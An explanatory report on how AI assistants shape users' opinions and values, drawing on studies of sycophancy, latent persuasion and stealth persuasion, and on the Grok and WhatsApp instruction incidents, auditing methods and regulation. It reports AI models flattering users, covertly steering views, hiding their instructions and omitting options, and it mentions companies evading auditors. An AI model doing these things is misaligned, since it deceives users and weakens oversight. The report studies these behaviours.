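Spiro looked for signs that AI's errors had spread to people, using forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus from before and after ChatGPT's launch. The forecasts moved toward the models' predictions, but no more than expected from people learning what was going to happen. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size Spiro estimated. The forecasters were also more accurate than the models and had little reason to copy them, unlike a family discussing a drug's side effects.

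Chen, Liu and colleagues (*AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, 2026) put AI agents into groups as members instead of advisers. Over 40 rounds, people described an abstract shape to randomly chosen partners without being told which were AI. Compared with all-human groups, the final descriptions were 8% more alike when an eighth of the members were AI, but 23% less alike when a third were and 14.5% less alike when half were. When three-quarters were AI, members agreed again, but on the kind of description the agents used. Groups led by agents listed triangles and squares, while groups led by people had settled on pictures such as a sitting rabbit.

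The agents had an advantage because they began with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. Agents built on the same model might have a similar advantage in a family whose members each bring one. But people care little about what to call a shape, and the agents ran on a fairly small model, so these thresholds are unlikely to apply to opinions about vaccines or politics.

### When a shared assistant corrects a group

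If the assistant is right and the family wrong, the same equations describe the correction of an error. When the assistant knows more than the people asking it, shared advice also loses less accuracy than the example of the two friends suggests. If three relatives judge a medical question independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority will be right 78% of the time. If all three instead repeat the answer of an assistant that is right 95% of the time, they will also be right 95% of the time. For a majority of independent votes to be as accurate, each relative would need to be right about 86.5% of the time. Independence is therefore most valuable when the assistant is no better informed than the people asking it, as with a question about what a particular school or employer is like.

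An assistant can also help without giving an answer. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, asked 138 groups of three strangers to choose the best of three job candidates. Each member had some information the others lacked, and what each could see pointed to a different candidate, so the group could identify the best one only by pooling their information. In some groups, an AI that did not know the right answer summarised the discussion, prompted quiet members and questioned early agreement.

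Without the AI, 32.6% of groups unanimously chose the best candidate, compared with 56.5% with it, whether it wrote to the whole group or to each member privately. When it wrote to the whole group, members revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about the best candidate, compared with 1.7 in groups without AI. This AI drew out differences between members that an assistant giving everyone the same answer would hide.

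Some of the improvement may reflect greater agreement rather than better judgement. A group counted as correct only if all three members chose the best candidate, and groups with the AI were much more likely to be unanimous in general. The task also had a right answer, and members earned a bonus for finding it together. A family deciding whether a grandparent should move into a care home has no such answer to find, though it may also decide badly if its quietest member doesn't share what they know.

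## How assistants influence values

A woman is deciding whether to take a better-paid job in another city or stay near her parents. An assistant might tell her that the train takes only two hours, which could change her mind about this one move. It might also lead her to care more about her career and less about living close to family, which would affect many later decisions too. The persuasion experiments mostly measured opinions on a single question, while values are what a person weighs when deciding, and how heavily:

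appeal of an option = sum of (weight of each consideration × how well the option does on it)

Suppose the woman gives pay a weight of 0.4 and closeness to her parents a weight of 0.6, and scores each option out of 10. The new job gets 9 for pay and 3 for closeness, a total of 5.4. Staying gets 5 and 8, a total of 6.8, so she stays. If the news about the train raises the job's closeness score to 7, its total becomes 7.8 and she moves, though her values haven't changed. If the assistant instead persuades her to swap the two weights, the job gets 6.6 and staying gets 6.2, so she also moves.

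A researcher can't tell from her decision alone which of these happened. The researcher would have to ask her to make a different decision some months later, such as whether her father should come to live with her, and see whether closeness still mattered as much to her. Experiments on AI advice rarely do this. They also have to allow for people giving extra weight to whatever somebody has just mentioned, an effect that may wear off.

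### The considerations an assistant raises

An assistant that gives personal advice can hardly avoid expressing values. A student who asks about careers will get an answer that favours financial security, personal fulfilment or the family's expectations, even if the student mentioned none of them. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus et al., 2025) examined which considerations Anthropic's Claude models brought up in real conversations. The study sampled 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025 and kept the 308,210 in which the answers depended more on judgement than on facts. A Claude model then labelled the values that seemed to guide each answer. Human reviewers judged that the labels fitted the conversations 98.8% of the time.

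Claude's answers expressed at least one value in 98.6% of these conversations, and about four on average. Users stated a value in only 45%. The gap is partly due to the method, because the researchers counted values that Claude only implied but counted users' values only when they were stated. Even so, Claude probably introduced many considerations that users hadn't raised.

The values Claude expressed most often were "helpfulness" (23.4% of conversations) and "professionalism" (22.9%), which affect how it answers more than how people live. Values tied to particular subjects matter more here. "Healthy boundaries", for example, came up disproportionately often when people asked about relationships. If someone complains that their mother phones six times a day, Claude may talk about boundaries, where an aunt might have talked about patience or duty. "Filial piety" was also among the 3,307 values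 listed, but it was rare. The study doesn't show how often Claude mentioned both sides of such a question in the same answer.

Claude mostly supported the values that users expressed and strongly resisted them in only 3% of conversations. In conversations about relationships and personal wellbeing, it typically reframed them, accepting the user's concern but pointing to another way of seeing it. Reframing is probably how an adviser most influences what a person weighs, because it gives the person a new description of their problem.

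Anthropic was studying its own product, and these models are now old. *RAIL in the Wild* (2025), a second analysis of the data, found that values related to privacy, accountability and some aspects of fairness were underrepresented. Both analyses describe what users were told, but neither followed the users to find out how it affected them.

Experiments on moral advice come closer to measuring the effect. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) took four dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. In all four, Reddit readers had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had sided with the writer. In two experiments, 1,605 participants imagined being the writer and read a reply that either endorsed their actions or agreed with the Reddit readers.

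Participants who read the endorsement rated themselves more in the right, by 2.1 points on a seven-point scale in one experiment and 1.6 in the other. They were also less willing to apologise or make amends, by 1.3 and 1.0 points. It made no difference whether the researchers attributed the reply to a person or an AI, or whether its style was warm or neutral. The endorsement had a larger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective, which may give AI an advantage over a friend who obviously takes sides.

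Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint (2025) suggests how this might work. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or to consider that person's point of view. An adviser who leaves this out gives the user less reason to think about other people's feelings, without having to argue that those feelings are unimportant. The researchers describe this analysis as exploratory, and it cannot show that the omission caused the change in judgement.

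### The wording it suggests

An assistant can also express values through the sentences it offers to write for people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of latent persuasion, in which suggested wording could change what people think as well as what they write. They asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote without help. The others had an assistant based on GPT-3 that offered to continue their sentences, and the researchers had secretly set it to argue that social media is either good or bad for society.

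Each version of the assistant made participants about twice as likely to argue its side as people who wrote without help. In a later survey, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said that it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. The effect on attitudes was about 0.2 SD in both directions, less than half the effect on the writing (0.5 SD).

Haste explains only part of the assistant's influence on what participants wrote. They wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post wrote more in line with the assistant's view. New arguments may not explain the influence either, because it appeared in the first sentence and didn't grow as participants read more suggestions. Jakesch and colleagues suggest that people without a settled view may work out what they think partly from what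 they have just written.

Only 10% of participants who shared the assistant's opinion and 30% of those who disagreed with it noticed that its suggestions were unbalanced. However, the researchers deliberately made the assistant far more one-sided than an ordinary product, and they asked about attitudes in the same session.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a 2026 follow-up led by Sterling Williams-Ceci and Mor Naaman, found similar shifts in two experiments with 2,582 people. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. These questions depend more on a person's values than the question about social media does, though changing one's view on the death penalty is still a change of opinion on a single question.

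Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* reports that biased suggestions changed participants' opinions more than reading ready-made arguments did. Telling participants about the bias, before or after they wrote, did not prevent the change. In Orchinik and Rand's experiment, by contrast, a warning roughly halved an AI's influence in conversation. This may be because people find it easier to discount an argument they know came from a machine than one they typed themselves.

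Suggested wording can also make people from different cultures write more alike. *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) summarises an earlier experiment in which Indian participants adopted American writing patterns when they used AI autocomplete. They accepted 25% of the suggestions, compared with 19% for Americans, and both the cultural content and the style of their writing changed. The paper also cites studies in which writers who used AI took more neutral positions and produced work that was less varied as a group.

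The email study examines complete drafts, which may matter more in private life than single phrases. How someone turns down an aunt's invitation depends on local ideas about how direct a refusal can be and how much the aunt's feelings count. If everyone in a family lets the same assistant write the refusal, those ideas could change without anyone deciding to change them. But in the experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, attitudes changed much less than writing did, so similar emails are probably a poor guide to how similar their senders' values have become.

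### Agreement with what the user already thinks

A sycophantic assistant makes people more confident in how they have applied their values, without changing the values themselves. Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models from companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on requests for advice and descriptions of bad behaviour. On average, the models affirmed what the user had done 49% more often than people did. In 2,000 Reddit disputes where readers had blamed the writer, the models took the writer's side 51% of the time. The models belong to the generation of GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figures may not hold for current models.

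Cheng and colleagues also ran a live experiment in which 800 people each discussed a quarrel from their own life with a chatbot. Those who talked to a sycophantic version were about 1 point more confident, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. These effects were smaller than those for imagined disputes, perhaps because people already know a good deal about their own quarrels. The researchers measured participants' intentions but didn't check whether anyone apologised.

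The experiments compared sycophantic replies with less flattering ones, not with no advice, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to think so. Its experiment with 1,099 people compared a sycophantic AI with a neutral one that offered several perspectives. After one conversation about a conflict, participants who used the sycophantic AI did not blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than those who used the neutral one. The two teams asked different questions, so their results don't directly contradict each other.

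Ibrahim and colleagues also ran a three-week trial, which is better suited to detecting a change in values. They assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters every other day with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to use no AI. Compared with the neutral version, the sycophantic AI had no effect on intellectual humility, but its users became nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the AI as to friends and family. They were also slightly less satisfied with their dealings with other people (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), although they spent as much time with them.

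Flattery could therefore indirectly affect what people weigh, by making them less interested in hearing from those who would disagree. In another experiment, 592 people described a problem and named someone they would normally discuss it with. After talking to the sycophantic AI, they felt more strongly that they had talked the problem through enough (0.26 SD) and expected making the other person understand to take more effort (0.18 SD). When 500 participants tried all three versions of the AI without labels, 54.6% wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

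An assistant may also disagree at first and then give way. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (Jiang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), 266 people each considered one of 50 controversial questions, such as whether parents should track their children by GPS. Some read a fixed statement against their own view. The others spent at least ten minutes debating with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to take the opposite side. For half of the debaters, the model also received personal details and the participant's opinions.

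The table shows the average change between the start and the end on a five-point scale, whichever direction it went in.

| What participants did | Change in the person's view | Change in the model's position |
|---|---|---|
| Read a fixed statement | 0.75 | None |
| Debated with a standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debated with a personalised chatbot | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated with the chatbot changed little more than people who read the statement, and some of the change in all three groups is probably because people don't always answer the same question the same way twice. The model's position shifted more than its users' positions did, and it shifted most when the model had the most information about them. Both users and the model were most likely to shift after a user told a personal story. Hackenburg and colleagues found much larger effects on people, but they had instructed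 their models to persuade, whereas Jiang's chatbot had mostly been given a position to defend.

An assistant that agrees or gives way mostly reinforces existing views, as the friends and relatives of Lazarsfeld's voters did. But a human adviser's agreement usually carries some information. A sister who shares someone's background may agree with them most of the time, but they notice when she objects. If two sisters quarrel and each privately asks a sycophantic assistant who was right, it may tell each that she was. Each then has what looks like an outside opinion in her favour, and neither knows that the other has one too.

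### Instructions from the company that runs it

The influence in the cases so far could have happened without anyone intending it. The company that runs an assistant can also influence users deliberately, by giving the assistant standing instructions about what to bring up and what to leave out.

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated posts on the social network X, including questions about baseball and a photograph, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. This is the false claim that white farmers there are victims of an organised extermination. xAI said someone had changed Grok's instructions without authorisation, so that it gave a particular response on a political subject. The company removed the change, began publishing Grok's instructions, and promised that employees would no longer be able to alter them without a review.

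Grok's replies were so out of place that users noticed within hours. A subtler instruction could go unnoticed for much longer. Tsirtsis and colleagues traced a bias on abortion to one of Grok's guidelines, and no one could have seen that bias from a single reply.

An instruction to leave something out is even harder to notice. In October 2026, news sites reported that WhatsApp had told an AI not to refer users to privacy regulators. Their source was *WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator* (Saltman, 2026). Dan Saltman works for Redact, which sells software for deleting old messages and posts, so the company has an interest in stories about how hard it is to erase personal data. Redact read the code of all 545 pages linked from WhatsApp's help centre. On 80 of them, it found a total of 102 blocks of text that never appeared on screen.

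Most of these notes were harmless, and some protected users, for example by telling the AI never to suggest entering a false age. Two were more troubling. One concerned WhatsApp users who have lost their main phone. Accounts can be deleted only from that phone, so these users must wait for automatic deletion, which can take up to a year. The hidden text for these cases read: "Do not recommend contacting any Data Protection Authority, regulator, or supervisory authority." WhatsApp's own privacy policy for Europe, however, informs users of their right to complain to a regulator. The other note barred the AI from citing privacy laws once a user had mentioned a lawyer or a court, even if the user brought up those laws.

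WhatsApp told WIRED that the notes were for its customer support chatbot, which is separate from the Meta AI assistant, and that a bug had made them appear in the pages. It said it did not want the chatbot to give legal advice. That is an ordinary reason for the note about lawyers but a weaker one for the first note, because mentioning that a regulator exists is hardly legal advice. The notes were gone from the pages by 18 October. InternetUA's *Скандальний злив коду* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on WIRED's, adds that WIRED's journalists confirmed the wording in archived copies of the pages.

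As The Hacker News' *WhatsApp Hid Instructions in Help Pages* (2026) points out, Redact did not examine the chatbot's answers, so it isn't known whether the chatbot ever followed the instructions. If it did, a user would have decided whether to give up or complain without knowing about one option. Nothing in the conversation would have revealed the omission, and the instructions were discovered only because WhatsApp made a mistake.

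### What developers promise

Some developers publish rules that would forbid much of this. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026 and used in training them, asks Claude to offer balanced perspectives, be wary of promoting its own views and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The stated reason is that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all in one direction could affect society far more than one person doing the same. The constitution also tells Claude not to flatter users or encourage reliance that isn't in their interest.

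Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict what it talks about, but the constitution doesn't let them turn it against its users' basic interests. Claude should also always be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so that they can look elsewhere. A support chatbot following this rule could decline to discuss regulators, but it would have to tell users there was something it couldn't discuss.

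OpenAI's Model Spec, the company's published rules for how its models should behave, bars them from pursuing their own agenda by steering users, including through selective emphasis or the omission of relevant viewpoints. It also includes a rule against sycophancy, which was already in place in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. A written rule does not guarantee compliance, but this one gave people a standard for judging the update.

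Tests of whether models follow such rules have had mixed results. Huang and colleagues concluded that Claude generally behaved as Anthropic intended, since most of the values they found fitted the company's aim of making it helpful, honest and harmless. Over much the same period, Cheng and colleagues found that models from both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed users' behaviour far more often than people did. Both findings can be true, because a model can express honesty and empathy in nearly every answer and still side too readily with the user. Neither study tested what a model does when a business tells it to withhold something its user would want to know.

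### Narrower values or broader advice

Researchers who study co-writing worry that a few companies could end up choosing which considerations millions of people weigh. Jakesch and colleagues argue that the opinions built into language models need closer monitoring and more careful design, and Science News notes that a biased model with enough users could sway a whole population's position on a policy. This could happen without the companies intending it, since a model trained mostly on American text will tend to suggest American phrases and reasons.

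A more hopeful view is that assistants can improve on the advice people get from friends and relatives, who often share their blind spots and may have a stake in the answer. A daughter who wants to leave the family business, for example, may hear only one side of the question at home. Even a chatbot that favours the user's leaning can present some of the other side, as the one tested by Conlon and Schwardmann did. Claude's long list of values also suggests that assistants don't promote the same values to everyone.

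Both sides could be right, because they are measuring different things. Suppose 100 families discuss twenty considerations about caring for an ageing parent between them, but each family discusses only three. An assistant then raises the same six of these with everyone. If people consult it as well as their relatives, each person hears six to nine considerations, and all twenty remain in circulation. If they consult it instead of their relatives, each person still hears twice as many as before, but only six remain in circulation.

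Much therefore depends on whether AI advice adds to advice from family and friends or replaces it. Ibrahim and colleagues found signs of both. Participants who used the sycophantic AI felt less need to talk a problem over with other people but spent no less time with them.

Researchers could directly test whether assistants narrow the range of things people consider when making decisions. They would recruit people from several countries who face a real decision, and randomly assign them to consult an assistant, the relative they would normally ask, or both. They would record what each person weighed, then ask about a different decision some months later. The results would support the worry about narrowing if the considerations people listed became more alike across countries, local ones such as duty to parents dropped out, and these changes carried over to the later decision. The worry would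 be stronger if assistants from rival companies all shifted people in the same direction, because people could not avoid the effect by switching assistants.

The hopeful view would gain support if people who used an assistant weighed more considerations than those who asked only a relative, while still differing from one another as much as before. It would gain more if they also gave more thought to other people affected by the decision, which is where Cheng and colleagues found sycophantic advice weakest. If a person's considerations changed during the conversation but had changed back by the later decision, the assistant would have influenced a choice but not the person's values.

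## How influence in private conversations can be measured and checked

Suppose an assistant begins to favour one side of a local ballot measure. A woman asks it about the measure, changes her mind and then persuades her husband. The company behind the assistant may have a record of her conversation with it, but nobody has a record of what she said to her husband. Researchers can study this kind of influence in several ways, and each captures a different part of what happened.

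### What each method can see

The company that runs an assistant has the most data on its conversations. *Clio* (2024) describes how Anthropic analyses millions of conversations with Claude without human reviewers reading them. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes the steps. A language model extracts features of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. The system then groups similar conversations and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50. Another model rates each remaining group's summary from 1 to 5 for how well it protects privacy.

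This kind of analysis shows what people ask about on a scale no outside researcher could match, and a company can use the same logs to study how its assistant answers. It doesn't show what users believe afterwards, unless they tell the assistant. Discarding small groups also hides rare subjects. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's count of 250,000 US conversations in September 2026, in which users asked for a voting recommendation 0.01% of the time. That is about 25 conversations, which a threshold of 50 would exclude. Anthropic could still report the figure, presumably because it was looking for such requests, but a slant on a subject nobody thought to look for might go unnoticed. Outsiders also depend on what the company decides to publish.

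Providers can only analyse conversations they can read. If Incognito Chat works as Meta describes, Meta cannot read those conversations, and a person who runs a model on their own computer sends its developer nothing. Even complete logs don't record what a user later says to other people. If a woman discusses a ballot measure with an assistant and then with her husband, and he later asks an assistant about it himself, the company still can't tell that she raised it with him.

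Outside researchers can test an assistant by sending it the same scripted messages from different accounts or on different dates and comparing the answers. This shows what the assistant says in the situations they thought to test, but not how often real users get into those situations or whether the answers change anyone's mind.

Volunteers can also donate their chats with an assistant, which contain real questions and answers shaped by whatever the assistant has stored about the user. If donors added their messages to friends and family from the same week, researchers could check whether the assistant's arguments reappear there, which no company's logs would show. But those people would have to agree too, and donors can leave out conversations that embarrass them. Messages that have disappeared can't be donated, and WhatsApp's Advanced Chat Privacy setting blocks exports.

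Tip lines work inside encrypted apps because a user who has received a suspicious message can forward it to a fact-checking organisation, which replies with what it has found. Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley (2024), in *Covert Campaigns*, recommend that messaging companies tell users about accredited tip lines and make them easier to reach. The forwarded messages show which rumours are circulating but not how widely, since people forward only what they find suspicious. If a sister passes on an AI's advice in her own words, that advice is unlikely to reach a tip line, and if it did, the fact-checkers probably couldn't tell that it came from an AI.

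Surveys can reach people on both sides of a conversation, whatever app they use. Olaizola Rosenblat and her co-authors surveyed more than 4,500 users of encrypted apps in nine countries without reading any messages, and also interviewed producers of political propaganda in 17 countries. Surveys are good at finding out whom people ask for advice but poor at tracing where an opinion came from, because people soon forget which ideas a chatbot gave them, as Zindulka and colleagues found. Someone who hears one of those ideas in conversation may never have known that it came from a chatbot.

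Researchers need a randomised field experiment to find out whether an assistant changed what people think. The best example so far is Velez and colleagues' eight-week experiment on basic income, and its recruitment shows who such studies miss. The researchers invited 4.97 million registered voters and enrolled 4,423, fewer than one in a thousand. Of those they randomised, 51.5% were registered Democrats and 83% had voted in 2024, compared with 39.3% and 72% of all registered voters in those states. Random assignment made the groups comparable with one another, but it did not make participants comparable with the people who ignored the invitation.

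### How many people an experiment needs

Small effects require large experiments. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it exists (80% power) and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't (the 5% level). For a simple comparison of two equal groups:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ effect)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from 80% power. For the stealth effect of 0.034 SD, the formula gives about 13,600 people per group, or 27,200 in all. An effect half that size would require four times as many people.

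Measuring attitudes beforehand reduces it. Most of the variation in people's final answers was there before the experiment began, because some had always liked basic income and others never had. If researchers know where each person started, they can remove much of this variation and look for the effect in what remains:

people needed = people needed in a simple comparison × (1 − R²)

R² is the share of the variation in final answers that the earlier answers predict. If the correlation between the two is 0.7, R² is 0.49 and the required sample size falls to about 6,900 per group. At a correlation of 0.9, it falls to about 2,600.

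Velez and colleagues had up to six earlier measurements of each participant's view of basic income. Their estimate had a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 0.018 SD. A plain comparison of their 1,154 stealth users with 1,412 others would have had a standard error of about 0.04 SD. Adjusting for the earlier answers and other background measures therefore removed roughly four-fifths of the chance variation, making the estimate from 2,566 people as precise as a plain comparison of more than 12,000.

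Even with that much variation removed, a standard test needs about 2,800 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD. The experiment had a little under a 50% chance of detecting an effect that small, or about 60% with the one-sided test that Velez and colleagues had registered. It could reliably detect effects of about 0.05 SD or more, so it is better evidence that stealth persuasion had no large effect than that it had an effect of exactly 0.034 SD.

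Influence on relatives is even harder to detect. The table assumes that 30% to 60% of the effect on a user passes to one other person in the household, as in the voting experiments by Nickerson and by Bhatti and colleagues. The last column assumes that earlier answers help as much as they did in the basic income experiment.

| Whose views the researchers measure | Effect (SD) | People per group, simple comparison | People per group, with earlier answers |
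|---|---|---|---|
| Users after eight weeks of stealth persuasion | 0.034 | 13,600 | 2,800 |
| Relatives of those users, if 60% passes on | 0.020 | 37,700 | 7,800 |
| Relatives of those users, if 30% passes on | 0.010 | 151,000 | 31,000 |
| Users after one overt conversation | 0.36 | 120 | 25 |
| Relatives of those users, if 60% passes on | 0.22 | 340 | 70 |
| Relatives of those users, if 30% passes on | 0.11 | 1,350 | 280 |

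Most universities could study how overt persuasion spreads through households, though not how stealth persuasion does. Researchers could give one person in each household a single persuasive conversation and question the other a few days later. If opinions pass on much less readily than voting does, for example at a rate of one-eighth, a simple comparison would need about 7,800 households per group, which is expensive but possible.

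Experiments that assign the same assistant to a whole family need more people, because relatives tend to hold similar views and each additional relative adds less information. The usual correction multiplies the required sample size by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of people in each family and ρ is the correlation between their answers. With four people per family and a correlation of 0.3, the required sample size nearly doubles.

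Consent is another difficulty, because a household study would have to ask the second person's permission to question them, and explaining the study too fully could make them guarded. Asking people about a subject beforehand can also make them think about it more, although repeated interviews made little difference in Erie County.

### Testing the assistant instead of its users

An assistant can persuade people only through what it shows them, and anyone with an account can see what it shows. This is a reason to examine the model rather than people's conversations. A provider can test its assistant on thousands of invented questions before each release without opening users' chats. Outsiders can do the same on a smaller scale, even with Incognito Chat, since they are reading their own conversations. Because outsiders can see the assistant's output, Velez and colleagues expect that independent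 audits can detect covert persuasion.

Such tests can take far less work than recruiting thousands of people for eight weeks. The stealth assistant raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. If a tester held n similar ordinary conversations, the chance of seeing at least one mention would be 1 − 0.966ⁿ, which passes 95% at 87 conversations. One mention would be weak evidence, because an unmodified assistant might sometimes bring up basic income too, so the tester would need a few hundred conversations and a comparison with earlier versions.

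Test results can differ greatly from ordinary use, as the preparations for the same experiment show. Before the experiment, Velez and colleagues tried the final instructions on 100 opening messages from participants' earlier conversations. The assistant raised basic income in 30% of them when told to argue for it and in 23% when told to argue against it, several times the rate in the experiment. The short tests also understated how much more often the assistant would argue for the policy than against it. Asking the assistant about its instructions would not have helped either, since DeepSeek V3.2, the study's default model, did not disclose them when asked in simulated exchanges.

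Memory and personalisation make testing harder, because an assistant may treat a new account differently from one with a year of history. The stealth assistant argued against each person's existing view, so it opposed basic income with 903 people and supported it with 519. An auditor who pooled answers from many accounts would have found arguments on both sides and might have judged the assistant fairly balanced. To find the slant, the auditor would need to give the test accounts opinions and compare the answers given to supporters with those given to opponents. Volunteers could also put the test questions to the assistants they already use, which would test assistants with months of real memory without anyone reading the volunteers' other chats.

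A test result also goes out of date. A company can change its assistant's instructions in minutes. At xAI, an unauthorised change had Grok talking about South Africa. Repeating the same questions every day would catch a lasting change but might miss one limited to a few regions or to the week before an election. A company that wanted to deceive auditors could try to recognise their accounts and give them a more neutral version of the assistant.

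Openly available models are the hardest to check because no single company controls how people use them. Anyone with enough computing power could alter one, as Kirk and colleagues did when they made Llama friendlier. Tests of the version Meta released would not show how the altered version behaves.

Testing an assistant can reveal a slant, but it cannot measure the assistant's effect on people. In the basic income experiment, for example, more persuasive messages did not produce more persuasion. Testing is therefore most useful as a warning. It can also show whether a remedy, such as an instruction to use only accurate arguments, changes what the assistant says, but an experiment is needed to show whether that change affects users.

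### What the law lets authorities find out

The European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the ban has applied since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* use a chatbot as an example of a system whose provider should build in safeguards before release, such as safe design, restrictions on use and user controls. If the provider checks for misuse after release, the checks should not become general monitoring of the people and organisations using the system.

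The threshold of significant harm probably excludes most of the influence measured in experiments. An assistant that talked people out of necessary treatment could meet the threshold, but one that made its users slightly more supportive of a basic income probably wouldn't, even if it hid its purpose.

The EU AI Act's disclosure rules have applied since 2 August 2026. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), chatbots and AI companions must make clear that they are AI by the start of the first interaction, unless it is obvious. Personal agents must also disclose whom they are acting for when they deal with other people. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Anyone with grounds to suspect a violation can complain to the authorities.

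These rules protect the user but not the user's family. According to the guidelines, someone who receives AI output from another person is not interacting directly with the AI, so the duty to inform them does not apply. The Act also places no obligations on people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so a brother can send his sister an argument ChatGPT wrote and let her think it is his own. A separate rule requires providers to mark AI-generated text so that software can recognise it, and systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. However, the mark is lost if the brother explains the argument in his own words.

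A 2026 amendment, published on EUR-Lex, gives the Commission's AI Office sole authority, with some exceptions, to investigate assistants whose maker also developed the underlying model, and AI built into very large online platforms. ChatGPT and Meta AI are in the first group. National authorities remain responsible for a companion app that runs on another company's model. The European Parliament's summary says the AI Office will have all the powers of a market surveillance authority, the kind of body that checks whether products are safe. Under EU product law, such authorities can demand technical documents and obtain products under a cover identity. For a chatbot, this could mean demanding its instructions and opening test accounts without revealing who is behind them. These powers are much better suited to examining the assistant than to examining what families say to each other.

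EU proposals on scanning private messages aim to find child sexual abuse material and adults grooming children. In May 2022 the Commission proposed letting authorities order services to detect both, including on encrypted apps. The method usually suggested for encrypted apps is client-side scanning, in which software on the phone checks a message before it is encrypted. Parliament's position of November 2023 excluded end-to-end encrypted messages, and the Council's position of November 2025 replaced compulsory detection with voluntary scanning. None of these versions would let an authority detect AI influence, because a scanner can compare a photograph with a list of known illegal images but has no similar list of opinions that came from an assistant.

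California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled, and to publish how they respond to users who express suicidal thoughts. Operators must also remind users they know to be minors every three hours that they are talking to an AI. From July 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how often they referred users to crisis services, without identifying anyone. These reports will not show how companions affect their users' opinions or decisions. People injured by a violation can sue, and a lawsuit could reveal a company's internal documents.

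China's rules go furthest, both in what they forbid and in what officials can examine. The measures, summarised in Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), took effect on 15 July and apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Providers may not flatter users so much that they become dependent and their real relationships suffer, or manipulate them emotionally into unreasonable decisions that harm their interests.

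Providers must keep logs and send the provincial internet regulator a safety assessment before launch, and again when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Officials review the assessments every year and can inspect a provider that has failed to carry one out. The assessments cover training data, complaints, users' ages and hours of use, and how the provider handles emergencies, but none of these items measures whether users' views have changed. The rules also exclude services such as question-answering and work assistants if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so advice about a drug or a job may fall outside the rules.

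The Chinese measures require a provider to notice when a user is in danger and alert a relative or other emergency contact. This is hard to do if the provider can't read the conversation, although automated checks inside sealed hardware might do part of it. One article of the measures bans both emotional manipulation and content that incites subversion or violates "socialist core values". An authority that can check companion apps for manipulation can also check them for the banned political content.

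### Encryption and the case for more access

One argument for giving authorities or researchers more access is that victims of covert influence don't know they are victims. If a companion app steered thousands of lonely people toward a bad investment, each would see only one friendly conversation and have no reason to complain. Olaizola Rosenblat and her co-authors acknowledge that encryption similarly helps propagandists by hiding them from election authorities and from the companies that would otherwise remove their messages.

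They nevertheless oppose weakening encryption, and their account of Venezuela explains why. After the disputed election of July 2024, opponents of the government organised protests on WhatsApp. The government blocked Signal, and security forces stopped people in the street to search their messages and detained some whose chats criticised it. The police had to take the phones one at a time, but if WhatsApp had been able to read the messages, the government could have demanded them all at once.

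Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues propose measures that leave encryption intact. Companies would limit how quickly anyone can create accounts, reserve mass broadcasting for verified senders, and add fact-checking tools such as a one-click search for the origin of an image. They would also separate private messaging from public channels and moderate the channels like social media. Lawmakers would require companies to explain how they operate and enforce their rules, but would not make them scan messages or trace forwarded ones to the original sender.

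These proposals date from 2024 and target organised campaigns, so not all of them help with AI assistants. Limits on fake accounts, for example, don't apply when a woman repeats an assistant's view to her husband. The ideas about transparency and tip lines apply better. A law could require companies to publish their assistants' standing instructions and a dated record of every change. Assistants could also have a button that sends a single answer to an independent reviewer. This would work even in Incognito Chat because the user chooses what to reveal.

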